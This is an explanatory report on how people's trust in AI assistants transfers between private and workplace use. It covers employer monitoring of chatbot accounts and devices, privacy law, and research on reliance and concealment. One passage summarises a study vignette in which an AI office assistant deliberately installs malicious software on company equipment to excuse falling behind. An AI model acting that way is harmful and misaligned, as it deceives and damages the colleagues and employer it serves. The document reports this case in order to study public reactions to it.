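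Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people thinking of officials as individuals but tending to regard algorithms as much the same. They argue that this impression is often wrong, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four more experiments in which people generalised from an AI's errors more than from comparable human errors, but attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from mistakes. That would fit Berger and colleagues' earlier finding that people were less averse to an algorithm that had made mistakes if it showed signs of learning.

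*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested whether watching one algorithm perform badly puts people off using unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, it does, apparently because people lose confidence in what they and an AI can achieve together. If so, the bank's chatbot could make Nadia doubt both the assistant's ability and her own ability to work with any AI.

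Most of the failures in these studies were failures of competence. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied wrongdoing instead in *The AI Double Standard*. In the first of two experiments, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant wanted an excuse for falling behind and deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment, which disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally.

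| Rated likelihood of immoral behaviour | After ordinary conduct | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |

In the first experiment, wrongdoing by one assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's misconduct lowered people's moral opinion of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but didn't affect their opinion of humanity when Ezal was a person. Participants judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, so they were harsher on AI only when judging the group.

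Manoli and colleagues warn that such judgements could reduce trust in AI, but they didn't measure trust or reliance. The double standard may also be partly reasonable. An adult has met thousands of people, so one more bad colleague should hardly change her view of humanity. She knows much less about AIs, so a new case should change her view of them more. Two AI products can also run on the same model, in which case a fault in one is evidence about the other. If the bank's chatbot and the contract assistant share a model, Nadia would be right to be wary of both.

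All four papers on how trust carries over between systems are about failure, so they provide no evidence that an excellent chatbot at home would make Nadia trust a different company's assistant at work.

### How much the subject matters

Trust also varies with what the AI is doing, so carry-over can explain only part of it. Kim and colleagues cite Ploug and colleagues, who compared healthcare, finance and law and found that the features that mattered most for trust in AI differed between the three fields. They also cite Grankvist and colleagues, who found that opinions of supportive and autonomous AI depended on whether it was used for healthcare, finance, education or decisions at work.

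Kim and colleagues' experiments on ultrasound scans and academic advising suggest that some reactions vary by field and others don't. An expert's error lowered people's opinion of the expert by similar amounts in both fields, but the way the AI was brought in affected the expert's perceived expertise differently. In the ultrasound study, people rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help or worked without it. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the ultrasound study watched a short video, while those in the advising study used an interactive system.

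This evidence is compatible with carry-over. Nadia could start out trusting legal advice less than travel advice, yet still trust it more than she would have without the good holidays. In the three-task experiment, people who moved to travel or pictures raised their estimates compared with people who moved to grammar. That looks like a sensible adjustment to the subject, but people starting on pictures had just come from one of the two less accurate tasks, so their estimates had more room to recover.

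### Accounts that serve both work and home

How often people can carry trust between work and home depends partly on whether they use the same tools in both. The most detailed figures come from Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026), which analyses about 1.9 million minutes of AI use over seven weeks on six tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Harmonic has an interest in the findings because it sells software for monitoring employees' use of AI, and the article urges employers to monitor more of that use.

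A language model classed 74.6% of the conversation minutes as business, 13.3% as personal and 12.1% as ambiguous. On personal accounts, 64.5% of the activity was for work. That share was 80.2% on the free version of Microsoft's Copilot, 60.6% on free ChatGPT and 40.5% on free Gemini. Harmonic Security suggests that employees use whichever account is already open and has their history in it.

People also used work accounts for private matters. Enterprise plans, which the employer provides and pays for, accounted for 45.6% of all personal minutes. Personal accounts, paid and free together, had almost the same share, 45.4%, so Harmonic Security overstates the finding when it presents it as the reverse of what security teams expect. Personal use of enterprise plans was only about 6% of all the time recorded. The published shares suggest that roughly a tenth of the time on employers' accounts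 was personal, compared with about a third on personal accounts, so people still treated the two kinds of account differently.

In *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*, Lagonsin (2026) gives the share of activity on personal AI accounts that was for work as 64.5%. Lagonsin first describes this as employees using personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time, but the figure leaves out activity on company accounts, so an employee who used only her firm's account would not affect it. Legal and governance teams did 81% of their AI activity on enterprise plans, compared with 39% for sales and marketing teams and 18% for operations teams.

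Harmonic Security could observe only devices that employers manage or that have its software installed. If Ruth asks about her fingers on her own phone, her question won't appear in the data. The personal share of people's AI use as a whole may therefore be much higher than 13.3%. Some questions may also be misclassified, since one about wrist pain could be private or could come from a manager writing advice for staff. The company doesn't report how often its classifier was wrong.

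Even perfect records of this kind would show only that the same person uses AI in both settings, not whether their trust carries over. Ruth might use one account for everything but trust it completely on recipes and hardly at all on contracts, while another employee might keep two strictly separate accounts and carry all his trust from one to the other.

### Asking people whether their trust carried over

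A survey could ask workers whether using AI at home has made them trust it more at work, but their answers would be hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time on a firm's contracts. After a year of private use, Omar's estimate of its accuracy has risen from 60% to 75%, and a colleague's has risen from 80% to 95%. Both would truthfully report that private use had raised their trust, but Omar's estimate is now accurate, while his colleague's has gone from slightly too high to far too high.

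People also don't know how much they would trust AI at work if they hadn't used it privately. A worker who trusts the assistant more than she did a year ago may credit having used it for her holidays, when the real cause is that the model improved or that everyone in her office now uses it. Those who tried AI at home and disliked it may have stopped, so a survey of people who use it in both places would tend to reach those with good experiences. If the survey's sponsor sells AI to employers, it also has a reason to publicise a rise in trust without checking whether the rise was deserved.

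An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign new employees either to use an assistant for private tasks for two months or to wait. Everyone would then use it on the same work tasks, to which the researchers know the answers. If the private users followed more of both the right and the wrong advice than the others did, private use would have made them more trusting. If they followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong, it would have taught them something about the assistant's errors.

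### What should carry over

Private use can teach people things that are useful at work. If Ruth notices at home that the assistant misreads a photographed recipe, she has reason to be careful with a photographed contract. If it makes up an opening time when it lacks the information, it may also make up a legal deadline. Knowledge of a particular kind of error carries over better than a general impression that the assistant is good, because she can use it to decide what to check.

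What Ruth learned at home about the assistant's faults may not fully apply at work. The assistant there may have the same name but run a different model, or the same model with a setting that makes it guess more often. It may also have access to the firm's documents, which could prevent some errors and cause others, such as quoting last year's price list. Ruth would do well to try a few cases with known answers before assuming it has the same faults.

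Someone who uses the same assistant at home and at work shouldn't carry her level of checking from one to the other, even if her opinion of the assistant is correct in both places. If it is wrong 5% of the time about both hotels and liability clauses, she might reasonably skip a ten-minute check when a mistake about a hotel would cost her £40, but not when a mistake in a clause could cost the firm £100,000. It would be appropriate for her to trust the assistant equally on both but check only the clauses.

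The checks available differ as well. At home, Ruth can ring the hotel, and she will soon find out if the booking is wrong. At work, she can consult a lawyer, but a mistake they both miss may stay hidden for years. She needs a doctor for her numb fingers, and she can't tell from the assistant's good work on the holiday and the contract whether it will send her to one when it should.

Confidentiality also changes between home and work. Ruth can decide for herself whether to tell an assistant about her travel plans, but a supplier's prices aren't hers to share. Even if the assistant has kept her own information private for a year, that doesn't make it a suitable place for the supplier's.

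### An assistant that remembers both settings

Some assistants keep information from earlier conversations and use it in later ones, so information can cross between settings along with trust. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant about her numb fingers at home and the next day asks it for an email to a supplier explaining why a contract is late. The assistant might helpfully mention the trouble with her hand. This would be true and relevant, but Ruth may not want the supplier to know it.

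In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what private information people will let an AI disclose in messages. They gave 169 US adults short scenarios with nine versions of each message, ranging from general to very detailed and from anonymous to fully identifying. One scenario involved a woman who had survived violence by her partner. The mildest version said that "a friend" was settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing gave her name and the support group she attended. Some participants imagined a person sending the messages, and others imagined that person's AI assistant sending them automatically.

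People were less willing to accept names and other identifying details when an AI shared them, but they weren't less willing to accept disclosure in general. People who imagined receiving the messages were 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept fully identifying information about the sender when an AI sent it. But they were 14 to 16 points more likely to accept a detailed version from an AI when the message was about somebody else and didn't identify that person. An AI memory that held back all detail would therefore not match what people wanted.

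A single list of private facts wouldn't fit every person or situation. Guo, Xu and colleagues found that 36% of decisions differed when they compared the same person in two scenarios, and 41% differed when they compared two people in the same scenario and role. An assistant that learned from Ruth's private messages that she talks freely about her health would often be wrong about what she wants a supplier to read, and it couldn't safely copy Omar's preferences either. The scenarios were hypothetical and didn't test any assistant's memory, so they show which disclosures people would object to, not how often those disclosures happen.

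People might want another AI to manage their privacy for them. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across different apps, relationships and periods of their lives. Most existing controls apply to only one app or device, so the interviewees improvised ways to cover the rest. The researchers then designed nine AI agents and showed them to 116 US adults as illustrated stories. The three agents ranked highest would all act partly or wholly on their own to tidy up information people had already shared.

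Participants in that survey said they trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. They had only seen drawings of these agents, so they had no performance record to base that trust on. An agent that protects the boundary between Ruth's work and her private life would also need access to information from both. If it made a mistake, or if the company behind it had other uses for the information, it could do more damage than the separate apps it was meant to control.

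Memory may also make the assistant's advice harder to judge. An answer can mention Ruth's last three contracts and her dislike of long meetings without being any more reliable on the law. Some stored details could improve the advice, such as a supplier's record of missing its last three delivery dates. Others could distort it, as when a preference for cheap hotels influences the choice of a supplier for safety equipment. Ruth would then be using a slightly different adviser from the one she tested, and from the one Omar uses under the same name.

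Separate accounts for work and private life would keep most of these memories apart if Ruth used each only for its own purpose. Evidence from Harmonic Security suggests that many people don't separate their accounts this way. If Ruth reviews a contract on her personal account because that account is already open, the supplier's terms may stay in its memory after she has left the firm, where her old employer can't delete them.

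## What an employer can see and control on devices and accounts

Ruth's question about her numb fingers raises the opposite problem, because she typed it into the account her employer administers. The firm may still have the question after she has left and can no longer open it herself. Whether anyone there can read it depends on the device she used, the account she was signed in to and the network that carried it. The firm controls each with different software, and may be able to read the question through one but not another.

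### The device

Device-management software lets an employer set rules for many phones and computers at once. After an employee enrolls a device, an administrator can require a passcode, install work apps or erase work data remotely. Microsoft's *What information can my organization see when I enroll my device?* lists what its product Intune reveals. The employer can always see the device's owner, model, serial number and operating system, but never browsing history, text messages, passwords, photos or the contents of the user's documents. If Ruth used a phone's browser to ask a chatbot about her fingers, Intune would not show the firm her question, or even that she had visited the chatbot's website.

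Employers can see more on devices they own. Intune lists every app on most company-owned devices, so the firm would know if Ruth had installed ChatGPT. The firm can also locate a lost phone and, on a company-owned Windows computer, look up file names and running programs. A file name like "wrist injury claim" would reveal private information even if nobody could open the file. On an employee's own device, the firm never sees the location and normally sees only the work apps, though some configurations reveal others.

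Full management applies the employer's rules to the whole phone. An Android *work profile* is a separate area with its own apps and data, which the employer can manage while leaving the private side alone. Stanford University's *University Configurations and Automation (Intune)* describes managing only the work profile on phones that staff own, without seeing personal apps or data. Apple's similar arrangement for employees' own devices, User Enrollment, lets administrators manage the organisation's accounts and data but never a personal account. Apple offers other enrolment methods for organisations that want the most control.

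But these limits apply to the management software, and an employer can install other software too. 9to5Mac, a news site about Apple products, says that Apple's management tools can't read browser history but that IT departments can put more invasive tools on a Mac. Harmonic Security's software, for example, monitors employees' use of AI. An IT department could truthfully tell Ruth that Intune doesn't show her browsing history, even if another program on her laptop records it.

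Employers can also use device management to control which assistants people can use. UT Austin's *Apple Intelligence* describes allowing Apple's own AI features on the university's managed devices but blocking their connection to outside services. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a product manager explains that organisations can turn off individual features but can't restrict people to the ones that run entirely on the device.

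### The account

An employer account comes with an administrator's console, where the firm decides who may use the assistant, which features they get and how long the vendor keeps their chats. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to view, export, keep or delete prompts, uploaded files and the assistant's replies, along with records of when people signed in. The firm can also let OpenAI use this data to improve its models.

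Only some administrators can read the chats. On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, only a workspace owner can grant access to the messages. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes two kinds of record for Claude Enterprise. The first, an activity feed, goes back up to six years and shows who started a chat or uploaded a file, and when, but not what anyone wrote. The second contains the prompts and replies, and the firm needs a more powerful access key to retrieve it. With the feed alone, Ruth's manager could see that she started a chat at nine in the evening but not that it was about her fingers.

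Records of what people wrote depend on the account they used, not on who owns the device. When Ruth uses Claude's desktop tools or its add-ins for Word and Excel while signed in to her employer's Enterprise account, Anthropic captures the session as her requests reach its servers, so the firm doesn't need to install anything on her computer. A work profile on her phone wouldn't protect her if she signed in to that account from the private side. The session transcripts are incomplete. For example, they leave out the model's internal reasoning and show images only as placeholders.

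Some features that sound private don't hide chats from the employer. ChatGPT users can lock a chat with a PIN, but according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the messages still appear in the logs available to Enterprise and Edu customers. An "incognito" chat in Claude stays out of the user's history and the assistant's memory. But Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that on business plans, the organisation's data exports include these chats and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days.

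Anthropic's *Export your organization's data* confirms that later exports leave out deleted messages, but Ruth can't delete a copy the firm has already downloaded. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and suggests that firms wanting a longer record download them continuously. If nobody deletes her question and the firm hasn't set a time limit, the vendor keeps it indefinitely, so a firm that reads nobody's chats today could still export it next year.

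The terms can also change. In May 2026, OpenAI reworded its enterprise privacy terms to let administrators view and export users' conversations, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such changes. Under the previous wording, only the users themselves could view them. The practice probably changed less than the wording, because in March OpenAI had already released a replacement for its older system for retrieving message logs. An employee who had read the old terms carefully could have trusted the account too much.

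A personal account can become an employer account. Suppose Ruth had opened her own ChatGPT account with her work email address. OpenAI warns that if the firm later took control of accounts on its email domain, the firm's administrator could gain access to her account's data.

### The network

Chatbot traffic is encrypted between the user's device and the vendor. A firm that only carries the traffic can usually see which service someone contacted and when, but not what they typed. To see more, it has to send the traffic through a *proxy*, a server that decrypts each message, inspects it and encrypts it again before passing it on. This works only if the device accepts the firm's security certificate, which the firm can install through device management.

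A firm can use such a proxy to keep personal accounts off its network. The proxy adds a list of approved organisations to each request, and the vendor refuses any account that doesn't belong to one of them. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* quotes the message shown to a blocked user, which attributes the block to network policy and refers her to an administrator. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, if the user still has an approved workspace, ChatGPT removes the others without telling her. Ruth might then ask her private question in the work account because it was the only one on the screen.

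The firm can block accounts without storing anyone's prompts. But a proxy that can decrypt the traffic could also record the text, and Ruth can't tell from the chatbot whether it does.

ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps are harder to inspect because they accept only certain certificates. To inspect them, the firm has to add its own certificate to the apps' list through device management, which it can't do on a phone it doesn't manage. It could block the apps on its network instead, but that would also shut out people using employer accounts.

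If Ruth uses her own unmanaged phone on mobile data, her traffic never passes through the firm's network. But the firm can set her work laptop to send traffic through the proxy even when she works from home.

### Four combinations

The table shows how these controls combine on the business plans for ChatGPT and Claude. The vendor also holds the text in every case and may look at it when its terms allow.

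| Device and account | Who can read the prompts | Who keeps them | Who can change the assistant's settings | When the employee leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's device, employer account | The employee and anyone the employer authorises | The vendor, for as long as the employer's plan and settings allow; the employer, if it makes copies | The employer sets the limits, through the account and the device | She loses the account and returns the device; the employer can keep the chats |
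| Employer's device, personal account | The employee; the employer only if it monitors the device or decrypts traffic | The vendor, under its consumer terms; the employer, if its tools record the text | The employee, but the employer can block the service or some features | She returns the device but keeps the account, including any work information in it |
| Personal device, employer account | The employee and anyone the employer authorises | The vendor, for as long as the employer's plan and settings allow; the employer, if it makes copies | The employer sets the limits, through the account | She loses the account; the employer can keep the chats and remove work data from an enrolled device |
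| Personal device, personal account | The employee; the employer normally can't, unless it has monitoring software on the device or decrypts its traffic | The vendor, under its consumer terms | The employee | She keeps the account, including any work information in it |

An employer's ability to read prompts usually depends more on the account than on the device. If Ruth uses her work account on her own phone, the firm can still read her chats. If she uses a personal account on her work laptop, the firm needs a monitoring program or a decrypting proxy to read them.

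When Ruth leaves, she loses access to the employer account, but her chats may remain. OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* says that Enterprise customers' retention settings determine how long a former member's chats are kept, while Business workspaces keep them indefinitely. With Claude, her colleagues can no longer open her chats, but Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed* says that the organisation's exports still include them. Only an owner of the organisation's account can ask Anthropic to delete a former member's data, so Ruth would have to ask her old employer to have the question about her fingers erased.

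### What the courts have allowed

An employer may be able to read an employee's chats without having the right to. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a California police sergeant who had sent personal texts, some sexually explicit, on a department pager. He kept exceeding the monthly limit, so the department read his messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. The Court ruled that the search was reasonable. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious explain in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that the review had a legitimate work purpose and that the department's policy had warned staff about monitoring.

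The decision supports a public employer that searches its own equipment for a work-related reason and goes no further than necessary. The Court chose not to decide how much privacy employees can expect on such equipment. The decision also rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government, not private firms. Adem and colleagues take it to favour monitoring under "clear and consistently enforced policies", but in this case a lieutenant had told the sergeant that he wouldn't audit the messages if the sergeant paid for the extra ones. If Ruth's boss assures her that nobody ever looks at the chats, she shouldn't rely on that too heavily.

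US federal law restricts private employers from intercepting communications, but its broad exceptions allow much monitoring of their own systems. Some state courts have given employees more protection. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's highest court held that an employee could expect privacy for personal emails she sent to her lawyer from a company laptop, where the firm's monitoring policy was ambiguous. Using a personal chatbot account on an employer's device is similar, but the law gives messages to a lawyer special protection that may not extend to a health question, such as one about numb fingers.

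The European Court of Human Rights set stricter conditions in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A sales engineer had opened a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages, including some to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and dismissed him for using its internet connection for private purposes. He knew that the company had banned personal use. The Court nevertheless found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life. For example, they had not properly examined whether the company had told him beforehand that it might read the content of his messages.

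*Bărbulescu* supports the rule that banning private use doesn't by itself entitle an employer to read everything. National courts must consider whether the employee had advance notice, how far the monitoring went, why the employer needed it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and what the consequences were for the employee. The judgment doesn't prohibit monitoring, and a firm that has a good reason, gives clear notice and keeps its search narrow might satisfy it. Because the judgment concerns a state's duty to protect employees, an employee would normally have to rely on it through the national courts.

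Unlike the other decisions, the Hamburg Labour Court's ruling of January 2024 concerned AI. German law gives works councils, which represent employees, a say over technology that can monitor staff. A works council tried to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts. According to *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025), the court ruled that an employer isn't monitoring its staff if it doesn't know who uses ChatGPT, when, how or how much.

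The court was deciding an application for an urgent order, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning depends on what the employer can find out, so an employer that gave staff work accounts, or installed software to record their use of private ones, could not rely on the same argument. The court also did not rule that private accounts are safe for a firm's confidential information.

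### Laws on telling employees

Some laws require employers to tell employees about monitoring before it begins. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, count 28 US states with workplace privacy laws of some kind and describe them as a patchwork. Maine's law, enacted in 2026, requires employers that monitor employees to tell them so, and to say what kind of monitoring they use, which data they collect and why. Employers must also tell job applicants about the monitoring at interview. The law limits surveillance in employees' homes, lets employees refuse access to their personal accounts, and imposes fines on employers that don't comply.

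New York also requires advance notice of electronic monitoring, but employers only have to warn that they may monitor any use of their systems at any time and by any lawful means. A firm could give this warning whether it reads every chat or none. Ruth would learn more from the notice Maine requires, which must include the purpose of the monitoring. Illinois law stops employers from demanding access to personal online accounts but still allows them to monitor the use of company equipment.

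Gelman and colleagues note that the EU's data-protection regulation leaves much of workplace privacy to member states. Regulators have still enforced it against employers. In 2020, a German authority fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping excessive records about employees in Nuremberg, including details of their health and family problems. An employer that collected the health questions its staff asked an AI assistant would be gathering similarly sensitive information.

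### Accurate advice on someone else's account

Suppose Ruth asks the same model about her fingers twice, once on her own account and once on her employer's. She could get the same correct answer both times, but using her employer's account also creates a dated record of her symptoms that the firm can read. If she later reports a work injury, the firm might use that record to support her claim or to argue that she should have come forward sooner. She therefore has less reason to trust the assistant with this question on her employer's account, however accurate it is.

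The employer's access may be an advantage for the supplier's contract. The firm can keep the review if Ruth leaves, and it can control how long the vendor stores the supplier's prices. The same account can therefore deserve more trust for one task than for another, even if the assistant is equally good at both.

The vendor also partly decides what administrators can access. Anthropic turns off data exports and the audit log by default on its plan for universities, and a university that wants them has to ask. Ruth's firm may have everything turned on, or it may have access to her chats and never use it. She can't find out by testing the assistant's answers, so somebody at the firm would have to tell her which records it collects, who can open them and for what reasons.

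## How employer control affects employees' trust and use of AI

An employer's control over an AI assistant could either lower or raise an employee's trust in it. Ruth, for example, may not know who at her firm can read her chats. If she fears that the firm will read her questions, she may trust the assistant less, ask it less or switch to another one. But the firm also chose the assistant and put it on her laptop, so she may assume that somebody has checked its answers. She could then trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

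Both effects could occur in the same person. Ruth might stop using the employer account to ask about her fingers, but accept the AI's advice on penalty clauses without reading the clauses. If a survey asked her for one overall trust rating, the two effects might cancel out and neither would show.

### Fear of exposure

Much of the research on this fear is about phones. Many firms let employees use their own phones for work if they accept some monitoring. In *Implications of Monitoring Mechanisms on Bring Your Own Device Adoption*, Lee, Warkentin and colleagues (2016) tested which parts of such a policy put people off. They asked US adults to imagine starting a job at a firm with a voluntary scheme. The 36 versions of the policy varied in what the firm monitored, how often, how far it controlled the phone, and whether it gave a reason. Each person judged three versions, and the analysis covers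 262 people.

People's intention to join depended most on what the firm monitored. Monitoring the phone's apps as well as company email lowered their intention roughly six times as much as monitoring constantly instead of at random. Monitoring the phone's location too lowered it further. Letting the firm control which apps people installed, or delete all the files on a lost phone, had a small effect. A sentence explaining that the monitoring kept company information safe made no detectable difference.

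Degirmenci, Shim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 542 employees in the US, Germany and South Korea for *Future of flexible work in the digital age*. Works councils at two multinationals had objected that managing employees' personal devices intruded on their private lives, and the researchers wanted to know whether employees agreed. Privacy concerns mattered more to Americans than to Germans or South Koreans.

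Lee and colleagues measured willingness to enrol a phone, and Degirmenci and colleagues measured concern. Neither study measured reliance on AI, and both predate ChatGPT. Someone who would never enrol her phone might still follow an AI assistant's advice on her work laptop as readily as anyone else.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Teebken, Hess and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Ruth's situation because it examines employees' willingness to share data continuously with an AI assistant as they work. Employees gave the benefits and risks equal weight, and their willingness depended mainly on personalisation, value to the organisation and whether they felt the assistant invaded their privacy. But this study too is about willingness to share data and adopt an assistant, not about whether people follow its advice when it is right.

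People have also turned down money to avoid sharing their data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes an experiment with 971 people from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The rest watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had been told about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

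Turning down $10 is better evidence than a rating on a questionnaire. Many participants earn extra income from surveys, so their answers were a record of paid work. However, they weren't dealing with an employer who could promote or dismiss them. Also, a quarter of the comparison group refused the money without hearing about the training.

For an earlier draft, *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) asked 1,039 employed US workers directly about employers. Workers who had seen the video about training said they would be more likely to evade monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. Some participants had useful work information in private messages or in the history of their personal AI accounts. The video made them about 6% less willing to share it with their employer.

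These workers worried that if the AI learned their skills well, it could weaken their position in their next pay negotiation. In Lee and See's terms, they doubted its purpose rather than its performance, so making it more accurate wouldn't reassure them and might make them more guarded.

### Being seen to rely on AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how one kind of monitoring affects reliance on AI. The study hired 450 US freelancers to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They answered, saw the AI's answer and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human-resources specialist would score their work, and a better score raised their chance of a second job at double the pay.

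Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same AI-assisted task. Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switches hidden | Switches visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
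| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference before the advice could be due to chance, but the other two differences are unlikely to be. Workers whose switches were visible followed the AI less and made more mistakes, even though the specialist could also see the mistakes.

Workers whose switches were visible hadn't become better at choosing which advice to follow. The advice raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points when switches were hidden and by 20.3 when they were visible. Almog calculated that randomly cancelling 14% of the hidden group's switches would have cut its gain to 20.4 points, almost exactly the same as the visible group's. Visibility therefore had much the same effect as the general warning on Ruth's screen. Every worker was less accurate alone than the AI, so following it less meant more under-reliance.

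The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. When the feedback would also mention their use of AI, 26% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% otherwise. Reassuring them that the specialist already knew about their good track record didn't help. Their fear had some basis, because when some of them later scored other workers, they marked people down for using AI. Three extra switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the scorers' pay depended on choosing accurate workers.

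This is good evidence that monitoring can reduce reliance without improving it. But the specialist saw only a count of switches, not private questions, and the job took about half an hour. If the AI had been less accurate than the workers, the same reluctance might have prevented mistakes. And because the workers feared what another person would think of them, they may have relied on the AI less while trusting it just as much.

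No experiment seems to have varied who owns the device, or whether an employer can read the prompts, and then measured appropriate reliance. Researchers could give employees the same assistant and the same tasks with known answers, and randomly assign device ownership and monitoring. They would need to record which questions employees decided not to ask, as well as which answers they accepted.

### When the company has approved it

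There is less evidence that approval makes people trust an assistant too much. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was adding an AI search tool to its human-resources platform. The tool answered questions using the company's own documents and linked to them. The researchers surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten.

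One interviewee thought people "innately trust things internally" and trusted AI too much. Thirteen of the 25 people surveyed said they never or rarely opened the sources for the AI's answers. Ali and colleagues see a risk that employees will accept fluent but wrong answers because an approved system produced them.

However, the interviewee was giving an opinion about colleagues, and people may skip the sources because they need only a simple answer. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.92 for the new platform and 3.72 for the old search system. Both belonged to the company, so the comparison can't show how its approval affected trust. The researchers also didn't score the AI's answers for accuracy, so they can't tell whether anyone trusted it too much. Other employees were careful. One said that an AI answer would never be enough to justify selling a house, and described also asking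 managers, colleagues and family.

Some extra trust in an internal tool is reasonable, because it may be able to search the firm's leave policy, which a public chatbot normally can't. But employees may misunderstand what approval means. Ruth's IT department could have approved the assistant after checking where the vendor stores her data, without testing it on a single penalty clause. At the company that Ali and colleagues studied, the answers also depended on the quality of the underlying documents, which could be outdated or badly labelled.

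The company also gave employees mixed signals about whether it stood behind the AI's answers. Employees could reasonably infer from its approval of the platform that it did. However, the manager responsible for the AI product said that staff were told they could use it, "but the risk is on you", and wondered how to persuade anyone to use it on those terms.

A much larger survey suggests that an employer's involvement needn't make people careless. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Employees who trusted AI at work more were less likely to say they examined its output critically. But those whose employers had measures for responsible use, such as monitoring the AI systems and making someone accountable for them, were slightly more likely to say they did. Knowledge of AI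 was the strongest predictor of whether employees said they examined the output critically. These are people's own accounts at one point in time, so careful employees may have been more likely to notice the measures.

### Use that the firm can't see

Employees who don't want their employer to see how they use AI can use a personal account. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work said they used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer and 18% paid for public tools themselves. They could choose more than one answer, so at least 12% used both free tools and their employer's. People who use free tools aren't necessarily hiding it. About two in five employees said their organisation had no policy on generative AI, and another 19% didn't know whether it had one.

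The survey's other headline figures also need their details:

| Employees who use AI at work | At least once | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 61% | 42% |
| Presented AI content as their own | 55% | 39% |

The 66% includes 24% who said they did this only rarely. It also covers both low-stakes work, such as a birthday message, and high-stakes work, such as a contract. The survey combines the two kinds of concealment into a single figure of 57%.

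About half of the employees who used AI had put company information into public AI tools. The share was 67% where the employer banned generative AI and 33% where it had no policy, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may be ineffective. But these percentages leave out people who obey a ban, because they don't use AI. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. At the firm without a policy, 60 use AI and 20 of them (33%) upload company information. At the firm with a ban, 15 use AI and 10 of them (67%) upload company information, which is a higher percentage but half as many people.

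Newer figures on concealment are hard to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a November paper on employees' unapproved use of AI, relies on this survey and on a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn. It reports that 52% of people who used AI at work in 2024 were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites the same Microsoft and LinkedIn survey for the claim that 53% of employees don't tell their employers. Being reluctant to admit using AI isn't the same as hiding it. Harmonic Security's records from 2026 show much work on personal accounts, but they don't show who was concealing it.

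*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that banned generative AI. Three used it on their personal laptops anyway. One person at a company with a more limited policy described the work only in general terms, fearing that details would lead to restrictions. Obeying a ban could make these professionals work more slowly than necessary, so they had more to lose from it than many colleagues.

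People also hide their use of AI when no rule forbids it. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) was proud of work done with AI but careful about admitting it because of the stigma. This caution is understandable, since supervisors in the experiment by Meyers and colleagues had much less trust in employees who had used AI. A lecturer had the opposite problem and wouldn't tell colleagues about a failed attempt to use AI because they were "in love with" the technology.

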